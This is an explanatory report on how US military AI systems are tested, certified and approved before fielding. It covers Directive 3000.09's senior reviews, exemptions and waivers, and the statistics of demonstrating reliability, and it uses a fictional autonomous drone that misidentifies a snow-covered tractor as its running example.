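# Reliability and safety certification of military AI before fielding

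## What it means to certify a military AI system

Certification of a military AI system is the formal process by which an authorised body states that the system meets specific requirements for a specific use. It comes before fielding, which makes the system available for operations rather than tests, exercises or experiments. Pentagon documents usually call this step "fielding" or "deployment", and "implementation" has the same meaning here. Certification relies on evidence, most of it from tests, and someone must judge whether that evidence is good enough. The most detailed public rules for that judgement are American.

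The evidence concerns two properties, reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its task without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the system works as specified. A system can easily have one without the other. A drone that never takes off is unreliable but harms nobody, while a drone that reliably attacks everything matching a badly written target description can kill the wrong people.

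### Learned models and hand-written software

The US Department of Defense uses "artificial intelligence" broadly, for machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, which includes a good deal of ordinary programming. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls hand-written AI "just software" and recommends the usual software tests for it, but test officials have difficulty with machine learning.

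Suppose an engineer writes a rule-based program to find tanks in thermal images. It looks for a hot patch of a certain size, compares the patch's length with its height, and checks for the outline of a turret. A colleague can read the program alongside the written requirement and ask what each line is for.

A machine-learning model instead gets its behaviour from data. To build one that recognises tanks, developers collect thousands of images, and people label the ones that contain a tank. A training program runs the images through a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, compares the outputs with the labels, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops shrinking. A computer vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning in terms of inputs and outputs. Developers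 can still specify what the whole model should do, such as find nine tanks in ten, but nobody writes a specification for the individual parameters, so a reviewer has no line-by-line description to check them against.

Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same images can produce different models. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI, instructs testers to account for this.

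Testers cannot try every possible image because there are far too many. When engineers cannot test every condition, they normally interpolate. If a gun fires properly at minus 20 degrees and at plus 40, someone who understands metal and propellant can trust it at 10 degrees without a test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* points out that learned models lack such an underlying theory and often react chaotically to small changes in input. Good results from a learned model at 500 metres and at 1,500 metres are therefore weaker evidence about its performance at 1,000 metres than similar results would be for the gun.

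### Four kinds of system

Military uses of AI extend well beyond weapons. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor. It has since launched a pilot in which AI helps to manage classified material (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Four kinds of use matter most for testing.

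Target recognition software picks out objects in sensor data. According to GAO, Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which helps commands locate them and direct analysts to unusual activity.

Autonomous vehicles and weapons move or shoot without a person controlling each action. In 2023, machine-learning software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the U.S. Defense Department's formal definitions for weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is human-supervised if an operator can monitor it and halt an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as many guided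 missiles do.

These definitions depend on the role of the human, so they can cover both learned and hand-written software. The Phalanx gun on US warships, which runs on hand-written rules, has been able to shoot at incoming missiles by itself since the 1980s. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the American definitions should be updated because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

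Decision-support systems sort information or recommend a course of action, and a person decides. The Israeli military has used one called the Gospel to recommend buildings in Gaza as targets. Testing such software on its own establishes little, because the outcome depends on how carefully people check the recommendations.

Language models produce text, and agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models, beginning with Google's Gemini. The Government Accountability Office found agentic AI among the military uses it examined. Official test methods are least developed for these systems. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until test procedures mature.

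The kinds overlap in practice, and this report uses a fictional drone that combines two of them as its example throughout. An operator marks an area on a map and launches the drone, which flies there and searches the ground with a camera. A learned recogniser labels the objects the camera picks up. When it labels something as an armoured vehicle, the drone attacks it, with no further decision by the operator. This is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, because the operator chooses the area and the time but the recogniser's output determines which vehicle the drone attacks.

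### A recogniser that has never met snow

Suppose the specification requires the recogniser to find at least 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles in view, at ranges up to two kilometres, over desert, farmland and woodland. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The developer trains the recogniser on images of the three landscapes, and it finds 94 per cent of the vehicles in a separate set of test images. The army fields the drone, and in January a brigade uses it over snow-covered farmland, although the specification didn't mention snow. The drone finds about half of the armoured vehicles and attacks a tractor with snow on its roof.

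Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and the recogniser legitimately passed. Validation means checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions of real use. The recogniser failed validation because the brigade needed a drone for winter, regardless of what the specification said.

"Verification" and "validation" also have narrower meanings that can cause confusion. In the Department of Defense guidebook, they apply to simulations and training data, not to whole weapons. Data scientists use "validation data" to mean the images they use to tune a model during development, so a contractor can truthfully call a model "validated" even if no soldier has ever used it.

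The 94 per cent was misleading because developers commonly draw test images from the same collection as training images, so anything absent from one is absent from the other. Specialists call a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes it as certain that models in use will meet conditions missing from their training data. As a partial remedy, the Department of Defense requires independent test data, which testers withhold from the developer and which must include examples unlike the training set, but these data will reveal a problem with snow only if the testers think to include it.

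Developmental testing, which takes place during design and building to find faults and check specifications, might not have caught the fault. A tester who works strictly from the document has no reason to look for snow, although an alert one might ask why it mentions three landscapes and no seasons. Operational testing puts the complete system in the hands of typical users under realistic combat conditions. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general rules for such tests, calls for the full range of natural environments, including relevant extremes. A winter trial would very likely have exposed the problem, whereas a July trial in the desert would have left out snow, as the developer did, at greater expense.

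Certificates would not have helped much either. An American weapon may need separate certificates for safety, airworthiness and the exchange of data with other equipment, each against its own requirements, rather than one for its AI as a whole. The drone's airworthiness certificate could still be accurate in January, because the aircraft flies well over snow. Even a certificate for the recogniser would have been accurate if it covered only the written specification.

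Approval, unlike certification, is a decision by a person in authority to let the system go into use. That person can refuse a system with every certificate in order, or accept one with known faults because the need is urgent. Approval can also carry limits, such as a ban on use over snow. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions for which it is approved, including targets, terrain, weather and enemy action.

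The approving official needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will behave as required. Assurance comes in degrees and depends on conditions. Engineers sometimes present it as an assurance case, a structured argument with the evidence attached. Well before the drone attacked the tractor, there was almost no assurance that it would behave as required over snow, because nobody had evidence either way. The attack was an unintended engagement, a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The possibility of such attacks is the main reason why approving an armed system requires stronger evidence than approving an office tool.

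### From requirement to use

A weapon begins as a requirement, in which a military service writes down what it needs. This is where the snow problem would have been cheapest to fix, with one more line of text. Until recently a council of senior officers also examined many of the services' requirements. In the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Pentagon's leaders told the council to stop doing so as far as the law permits, and made each service responsible for its own. ("Department of War" has been a second name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.)

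A company then builds the system under contract. A government programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. The programme manager also works out which certificates the system needs and when, and involves the certifying bodies in planning tests.

The offices above the programme manager are changing. The air force is replacing its programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", as it announced in *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing*. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.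 The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who independently oversees the Pentagon's operational testing, also undertook to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals in the office's *2025 Annual Report*.

The order of the work varies less than the job titles do. Company and government test teams run developmental tests while engineers can still change the design. Testers are more useful the earlier they are involved, especially if they can question the requirement itself. GAO reviewed the department's test policies and found that the rules for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely left out early tester involvement and other good practices.

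An operational test agency conducts the next round of tests. Each military department has one. Under the Department of Defense instruction, it reports directly to the head of the service, which keeps it outside the programme manager's chain of command. DOT&E monitors the tests of systems on an oversight list and reports on them independently. A senior acquisition official, the milestone decision authority, then uses the results to decide whether the programme moves ahead. Under Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons also need approval from a small group of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

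After fielding, the system passes to ordinary, non-test units. The air force declares "initial operating capability" when one of these units can use the system effectively. "Full operational capability" means the system can perform all its intended missions, and it may follow years later.

In the traditional air force sequence, a system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes both is fielded. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence fails for AI because operating conditions shift and models need retraining. The drone's recogniser would need retraining after its first winter. If the developer retrains it with ten thousand added snow scenes, the brigade receives a model whose parameters may all have changed, while the 94 per cent result was measured on the old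 model.

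## What must be shown before fielding

Whether the brigade's retrained recogniser needs fresh approval depends on what officials originally approved. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for American weapons that select their own targets. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon must pass two senior reviews. Officials mostly examine designs and plans at the development review, while at the fielding review they look for what people have already built, tested and taught.

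On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the new version has come out, so the details here are from the January 2023 version and may differ in its successor. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but its main aim is faster adoption of AI. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego also warned that enemies might deliberately manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an accident that cost the United States its access to a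 base.

A Senate committee wants to make the reviews harder to weaken. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the existing process into law and add testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Where development ends and fielding begins

For the largest programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, when they get permission to engineer the weapon in full. For the rest, it starts after the preliminary design review. Work before these points counts as research. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the directive came out, told reporters that it did not cover science and technology work. According to Breaking Defense, a trade news site, this phase includes laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. Engineers can therefore fly an early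 self-targeting drone on a test range without either of the directive's reviews.

Fielding begins when a weapon becomes available for operational use, whatever the type of contract. The Department of Defense definition explicitly includes prototyping efforts. An army that ships twenty prototype drones to a brigade at the front has fielded them, even if it has not fired any, has not decided to buy more, and still calls the project a demonstration.

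Three officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and before fielding it is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who is responsible for buying weapons and keeping them working.

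So neither official who oversees testing signs at the fielding review. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing but signs only before development. DOT&E does not sign at either point. The working group that advises the signatories includes representatives of both offices, along with lawyers, the department's AI office and the Joint Staff. A bad test result should therefore reach the people who decide, though the directive does not oblige them to refuse the weapon because of it.

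### The two lists compared

Paragraph 4.1.c lists what the three officials must verify before development, and 4.1.d what they must verify before fielding.

| Subject | Before development (4.1.c) | Before fielding (4.1.d) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its doctrine and its training let them do so, and let them use it lawfully |
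| Limits of time and place | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits; otherwise the weapon stops or gets further input from the operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The protections are in place, and so is a monitoring regime |
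| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance and reliability under those conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
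| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

In most rows, officials first verify an intention and then, at fielding, a fact. The ethics row is an exception because even at fielding they verify only that future use "will be consistent" with the principles.

The row on human judgement does not require a person to approve each attack. Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite an American rule that a human must be "in the loop" in this sense, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such rule exists. A commander who understands well how a self-targeting weapon behaves, and decides where and when to launch it, may be exercising enough judgement. The directive doesn't define how much judgement is "appropriate".

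It also sets no numerical pass mark for the tests. Before fielding, officials verify that the tests assess reliability and effectiveness in a way that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could kill many people needs stronger evidence than one that could wreck a radio mast. "Minimising" failures here means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, since a weapon that never attacked anything would otherwise score best.

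Testers must have demonstrated fast reprogramming by the fielding review, which is an unusual requirement. The department imposes it because it expects to discover some unwanted behaviour only in operations, a realistic expectation for learned software.

Two subjects on the development list have no separate item on the list for fielding. The first is whether attacks stay within the intended time and area, which the directive's general policy on testing still covers. The second is the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The reference to unintended engagements should lead reviewers to consider this risk, including how often a drone attacks tractors, but a checklist with an explicit item for demonstrated harm to non-targets would be safer.

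### The example drone at both reviews

The fictional drone needs both reviews because its recogniser picks the vehicles. Under the directive, an operator can select a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. Neither a general class of target nor a single model of tank counts as a group, so an operator who chooses "armoured vehicles in this valley" has not selected the targets.

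Before development, the army presents a design, a test plan and a preliminary legal opinion. Under the design, the drone will attack only inside the marked area, for at most 40 minutes, and will then disarm itself and land. The army plans to keep it away from villages. The developer has not trained the final recogniser yet, so the 94 per cent result does not exist at this stage. A reviewer could still spot the snow problem by comparing the test plan with a map of where the army expects to fight.

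Two years later the army comes back for permission to field the drone. The recogniser has now scored 94 per cent on a set of stored images, but the officials are approving a weapon, so they need results from the complete drone, with soldiers operating it and someone playing the enemy. The army has to show that its training course works and that operators know how to stop the drone. The developer needs to have shown that it can retrain and reload the recogniser quickly.

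The monitoring regime may matter most for this drone. It is meant to catch changes in the environment, the data or the use of the weapon that could contribute to failures, such as the first snowfall. If the brigade had been logging ground conditions along with what the drone found and missed, it might have grounded the drone before the attack on the tractor.

These requirements don't guarantee that the drone will be tested in winter. The directive requires realistic conditions but doesn't list them, so the three officials could approve the drone in good faith if their briefing papers never mentioned snow. If the army later changes the algorithms, targets or operating environment so much that the drone falls outside the scope of that approval, it must go back for senior review. When the software is a retrained model, it is hard to decide whether it has changed that much.

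### When senior review falls away

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review under the Department of Defense directive:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against urgent or massed attacks, and that target equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, and that target equipment;
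- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does.

Suppose the army changes the drone so that it circles, sends back pictures and attacks only the vehicle that the operator taps on a screen. The drone is now semi-autonomous and no longer needs senior review. Its recogniser could be unchanged and still label a snow-covered tractor as armour, and the protection against that error is an operator looking at a small picture, perhaps in a hurry. If the developer then adds a fallback mode in which the drone picks its own target when jamming cuts the radio link, the drone needs senior review again, because the exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode.

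Or suppose the drones still choose their own targets, but the army keeps them in a launcher at a base full of soldiers. When a column of armoured vehicles rushes the gate, the drones launch automatically while an operator watches, ready to call them off. This use also escapes senior review, provided that all the conditions hold. If the army sends the same drones 30 kilometres up the road to destroy the column before it sets out, they are no longer defending the base and need the review. The directive gives no distance at which "local defense" ends, so at some point between the gate and 30 kilometres, whether the drones need review becomes a matter of opinion. Drones defending an unstaffed radar station would not qualify, because the exemption for installations covers only staffed ones.

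The exemption that the 2023 revision added for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles looks like the loosest. It does not require the attack to be urgent or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies. It could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them so long as it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have humans inside.

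The 2023 text also lets a defensive weapon and its supervisor be in different places, connected by a network. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may go on firing if the network fails. That could save a base whose communications the enemy has jammed, but it could also lead to mistaken firings like those by Patriot air-defence launchers in 2003. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that people can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, and a weapon that keeps firing after losing its link would arguably not meet that definition. But the definition covers only the weapon's design, so it may not restrain a commander who is under missile attack.

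Exempt weapons must still be tested. The directive requires verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational tests for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department buys them or whether its central test offices oversee them. The tests must include repeated cyber testing and a search for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must also check that it is robust. The department's acquisition guidance must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders cannot then change how the weapon is used without specific approval, so they could not send the drones in launchers to search for targets up the road. Exemption does remove the guarantee that three senior officials outside the military service that wants the weapon will examine the evidence.

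The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, and decision-support software usually belongs in the last group. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that this exclusion is out of date. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike, because they say it can "select and engage" just as a drone does. As they acknowledge, the definition already depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, so it may well cover software that attacks with no operator involved. Software that only makes recommendations is a harder case. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission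 planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Waivers for urgent need

An autonomous weapon that fits no exemption can still avoid senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or set a time limit. The waiver applies only to the reviews and their checklists. The duty to test is in another part of the directive, so an urgent programme must still be tested.

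The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The law also covers "any successor directive", so the duty will still apply after the rewrite that the White House ordered. The notices will let the committees count waivers but not block them, and a drone could fight much of a campaign before a notice is due.

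Outsiders have so far known very little about how the department applies any of these rules. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had needed the senior review. Either no programme had met the criteria, or any that did had received waivers. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked over several months which weapons officials had reviewed or would review, the department declined to say. The two checklists are therefore good evidence of what the department considers necessary, but they do little to show which checks any particular weapon has undergone.

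### Why readiness levels don't mark the line

Engineers use technology readiness levels to describe how finished a system is. The scale, which NASA devised and the Pentagon adopted, runs from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has proved itself in real missions. At level 6 a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, at level 7 one has worked in an operational environment, and at level 8 the finished system has passed its tests. American programmes conventionally aim for level 6 before formal development. The scale is useful at that point because the main question is whether the technology is mature enough to build a programme on. The decision to field a system, however, does not correspond to a particular level, such as 8.

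It doesn't, and the mismatch runs in both directions. An army that hands a level 7 prototype to a unit for operations has fielded it. A level 8 drone can sit in a warehouse for a year because the lawyers have not finished or because nobody has trained the operators. Level 9 makes even less sense as an entry condition. On NASA's scale a system reaches it by flying successful missions, which a weapon could do only after fielding. (The Pentagon's version gets round this by also counting operational tests under mission conditions.)

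Learned models make this problem worse. The drone's recogniser might score 8 over farmland in July but 4 over the same farmland in January, and retraining it would make both scores out of date.

A readiness scale designed for AI could fix part of this by tying each level to a named mission and model version, and by covering the data and the trained users as well as the technology. But a level is still one number, and the fielding review has many separate items, any of which can be missing. A drone with excellent test results and no legal review might get the same score as one with poor test results and a finished legal review. An official can use the score to decide whether the review is worth holding yet, but it would be a mistake to use it in place of the review.

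### Testers who arrive late

Most faults are expensive to correct by the time of the fielding review, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's main test policies do little to involve testers earlier. GAO compared these policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers in the first decisions about a programme, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and getting continual feedback from users. The rules for software and urgent purchases included more of these practices than the rules for major programmes and the faster "middle tier" route, and the army, navy and air force had generally added little of their own. The weapons programmes' plans that GAO examined had the same gaps.

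The audit covered weapons programmes in general, so it is not direct evidence about AI. But involving testers late probably does more damage when a weapon contains a learned model. Testers of the example drone need independent test data, access to the recogniser itself, and a right to the data from every retraining. The army can write all of this into the first contract. If it waits until the drone is nearly finished, it will have to bargain with a company that already has the job.

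In June 2025 GAO put the average expected time to a first usable capability at about 12 years across 79 major programmes, up from 10 years in 2019. GAO attributes the delays to optimistic early assumptions about how weapons will do in tests, which the tests then expose, though programme managers often blame the testing itself. Without the tests, those assumptions would go uncorrected until the weapons were used in combat.

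GAO made 13 recommendations, most of them to rewrite policies so that programmes must involve testers in the acquisition strategy, test in cycles and keep seeking users' feedback. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but GAO stood by them all. In November 2025, some months after the department received the draft report, Hegseth ordered an overhaul of weapons buying that included modern test facilities, fewer test requirements and less oversight of tests. The order came too late for GAO to assess whether the changes would address the problems it had found.

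## Reliability: what can be measured and how much testing it takes

Tests expose an optimistic assumption only if testers measure the right quantity and measure it often enough. Neither is simple for the example drone. Its recogniser found 94 per cent of the armoured vehicles in a set of stored images, but that is one of at least five percentages a briefing paper could present as the drone's reliability.

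### Five percentages

Suppose a drone with a better recogniser flies over farmland and its camera picks up 100,000 objects. One in 1,000 is an armoured vehicle, and the rest are tractors, cars, barns and rocks. The recogniser raises an alarm for 99 per cent of the armoured vehicles and 1 per cent of the other objects.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 99 | 1 | 100 |
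| Other objects | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All objects | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real targets that set off an alarm, here 99 out of 100. Specificity is the share of other objects that do not set one off, here 99 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all objects that the recogniser classifies correctly, also 99 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 99 out of 1,098, or about 9 per cent. If the drone attacked at every alarm, about ten in eleven attacks would hit something other than an armoured vehicle.

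Precision is so low because targets are rare. Other objects outnumber armoured vehicles by 999 to one, so a 1 per cent error rate among them produces ten times as many alarms as the vehicles do. To reach 90 per cent precision over the same farmland, the developer would have to cut the false alarms from 999 to 11, which requires a specificity of about 99.99 per cent. On a test set in which half the objects are armoured vehicles, the original recogniser would also reach 99 per cent precision. Precision on stored images is therefore of little use unless testers know how common targets will be where the brigade fights.

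None of these four figures can replace another, because a useless recogniser can score well on any one of them. A recogniser that never raises an alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate over this farmland. One that labels every object as armour has perfect recall. One that flags only a single tank parked in the open, and misses the other 99 vehicles, has perfect precision.

Most recognisers give each object a score, and the developer chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A higher cut-off means fewer false alarms and more misses. Developers often plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off, which produces a ROC curve. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) warns that such curves can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent looks excellent on a ROC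 curve, but a plot of precision against recall would show the 9 per cent precision.

Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with records that lump different errors together. In their example, a safety monitor in a driverless car makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and failing to intervene twice. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would have to guess the split, and even a deliberately cautious guess can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Similarly, a drone's log that listed four unexplained errors would not show whether the drone had missed tanks or destroyed tractors.

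The fifth percentage is mission reliability, the probability that the whole drone does its job on a given flight. Suppose it reaches the area 95 per cent of the time, the recogniser finds the vehicle 94 per cent of the time, and the warhead works 96 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, mission reliability is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86 per cent. An army that counts every destroyed tank as a success could report high mission reliability even if the drone also destroyed tractors.

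Mission reliability isn't always the right measure of the whole system either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate for equipment that controls a dangerous process continuously, and a probability of failure on demand for equipment that waits for an emergency. Probability of failure on demand fits the drones in launchers at the base gate, while mission reliability fits the drone that searches a valley, since each search is a mission.

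What an error rate means also depends on whether it is measured per image or per flight. At ten images a second, the recogniser processes 24,000 images in a 40-minute flight. If it makes a serious error on one image in a million, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one serious error during the flight is about 2.4 per cent, or roughly one flight in 42.

### Counting flights without a failure

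The simplest reliability test is to fly the drone a fixed number of times and accept it only if every flight succeeds. If each flight succeeds with probability R, the probability that n flights in a row succeed is Rⁿ. A drone that succeeds nine times in ten has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent, of completing 29 flights without a failure, and a worse drone has an even smaller chance.

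To show a reliability of R with confidence C, testers need enough flights for Rⁿ to be no greater than 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number that will do:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

| Reliability to be shown | Acceptable failure rate | Flights without failure at 95% confidence | Time needed at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
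| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 820 years |

Because ln(0.05) is about −3, the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the acceptable failure rate. Each extra nine in the required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of tests by ten.

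The 95 per cent means that a system worse than the stated limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. An army that tested twenty designs, all slightly too unreliable, could expect about one of them to pass. People often misread the figure as the probability that the drone is good enough.

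The test can also fail drones that comfortably exceed the 90 per cent requirement. A drone with a true reliability of 95 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 flights without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they raise the number of flights to 46, but they must decide this before testing starts. If they start again after each failure until they get 29 clean flights, the result no longer gives 95 per cent confidence.

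For the example drone, the army needs separate calculations for misses and for wrongful attacks. The specification requires the recogniser to find 90 per cent of armoured vehicles, and a test with 29 vehicles and no misses would show that it does. A recogniser that really finds 94 per cent would pass this test only about one time in six, so the army would do better to run a longer test and allow some misses.

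Wrongful attacks are a bigger problem. To show that the drone attacks fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, the army must send it past 2,995 of them without an attack. Even that rate may be too high, because if the drone passes 20 civilian vehicles on a typical flight, it would wrongly attack one about every 50 flights.

A large test can also include too few flights in a particular condition. Suppose the drone makes 299 successful flights, five of them over snow. At 95 per cent confidence, the five flights show only that it works over snow at least 55 per cent of the time. If the army wants to show 99 per cent reliability in each of three landscapes, in summer and in winter, it needs six sets of 299 successful flights, or 1,794.

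### Why war breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that each flight is an independent trial, that test conditions match conditions in use, and that the drone does not change. All three assumptions are reasonable approximations for some peacetime equipment but doubtful in war.

Failures tend to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. A drone that mistakes one snow-covered tractor for armour will probably mistake the next one too, so twenty passes over the same field provide much less evidence than twenty independent trials. Fifty drones launched on the same morning with the same recogniser could all make the same error.

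Salako and Zhao found that assuming test results are independent sometimes does no harm and sometimes makes claims too optimistic. They also found situations in which a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. An unbroken run of successes might only mean that testers kept repeating the same easy case.

To predict performance in use, testers should match the mix of test cases to the mix users will meet, which engineers call the operational profile. A taxi company can estimate how often it rains in a city, but an army may not know which country it will fight in, and the enemy will try to change the mix once it learns what a drone misses. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to measure how stressful an environment was for software, and so could not use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

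The third assumption fails when the developer retrains the recogniser. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much the new fault could reduce reliability. So the army can't simply add the old model's 299 flights to the new model's record.

Testers also need to know whether each trial succeeded. On a test range they can inspect the wreck, but in a war nobody may ever find out what the drone hit, and there may be no record of a tank it missed. Thousands of combat flights could therefore still provide poor data on reliability.

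### The case against very high claims

Even when all the assumptions hold, testing takes too long to confirm very low failure rates. The classic argument concerns civil airliners, where some critical equipment must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

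Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible ways around this problem. One is to fix faults as they appear, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. They applied this method to data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. On that curve, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

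Redundancy is the other way to try to reduce the testing needed. If three teams write separate programs and the system follows the majority, it goes wrong only when at least two programs fail together. Three programs that each fail once in a million runs, independently, would produce a wrong majority about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers could measure the rate of shared failures directly, but at the low rates that matter this would take as long as testing the whole system. The same objection applies to three recognisers in one drone, especially if all three were trained on images without snow.

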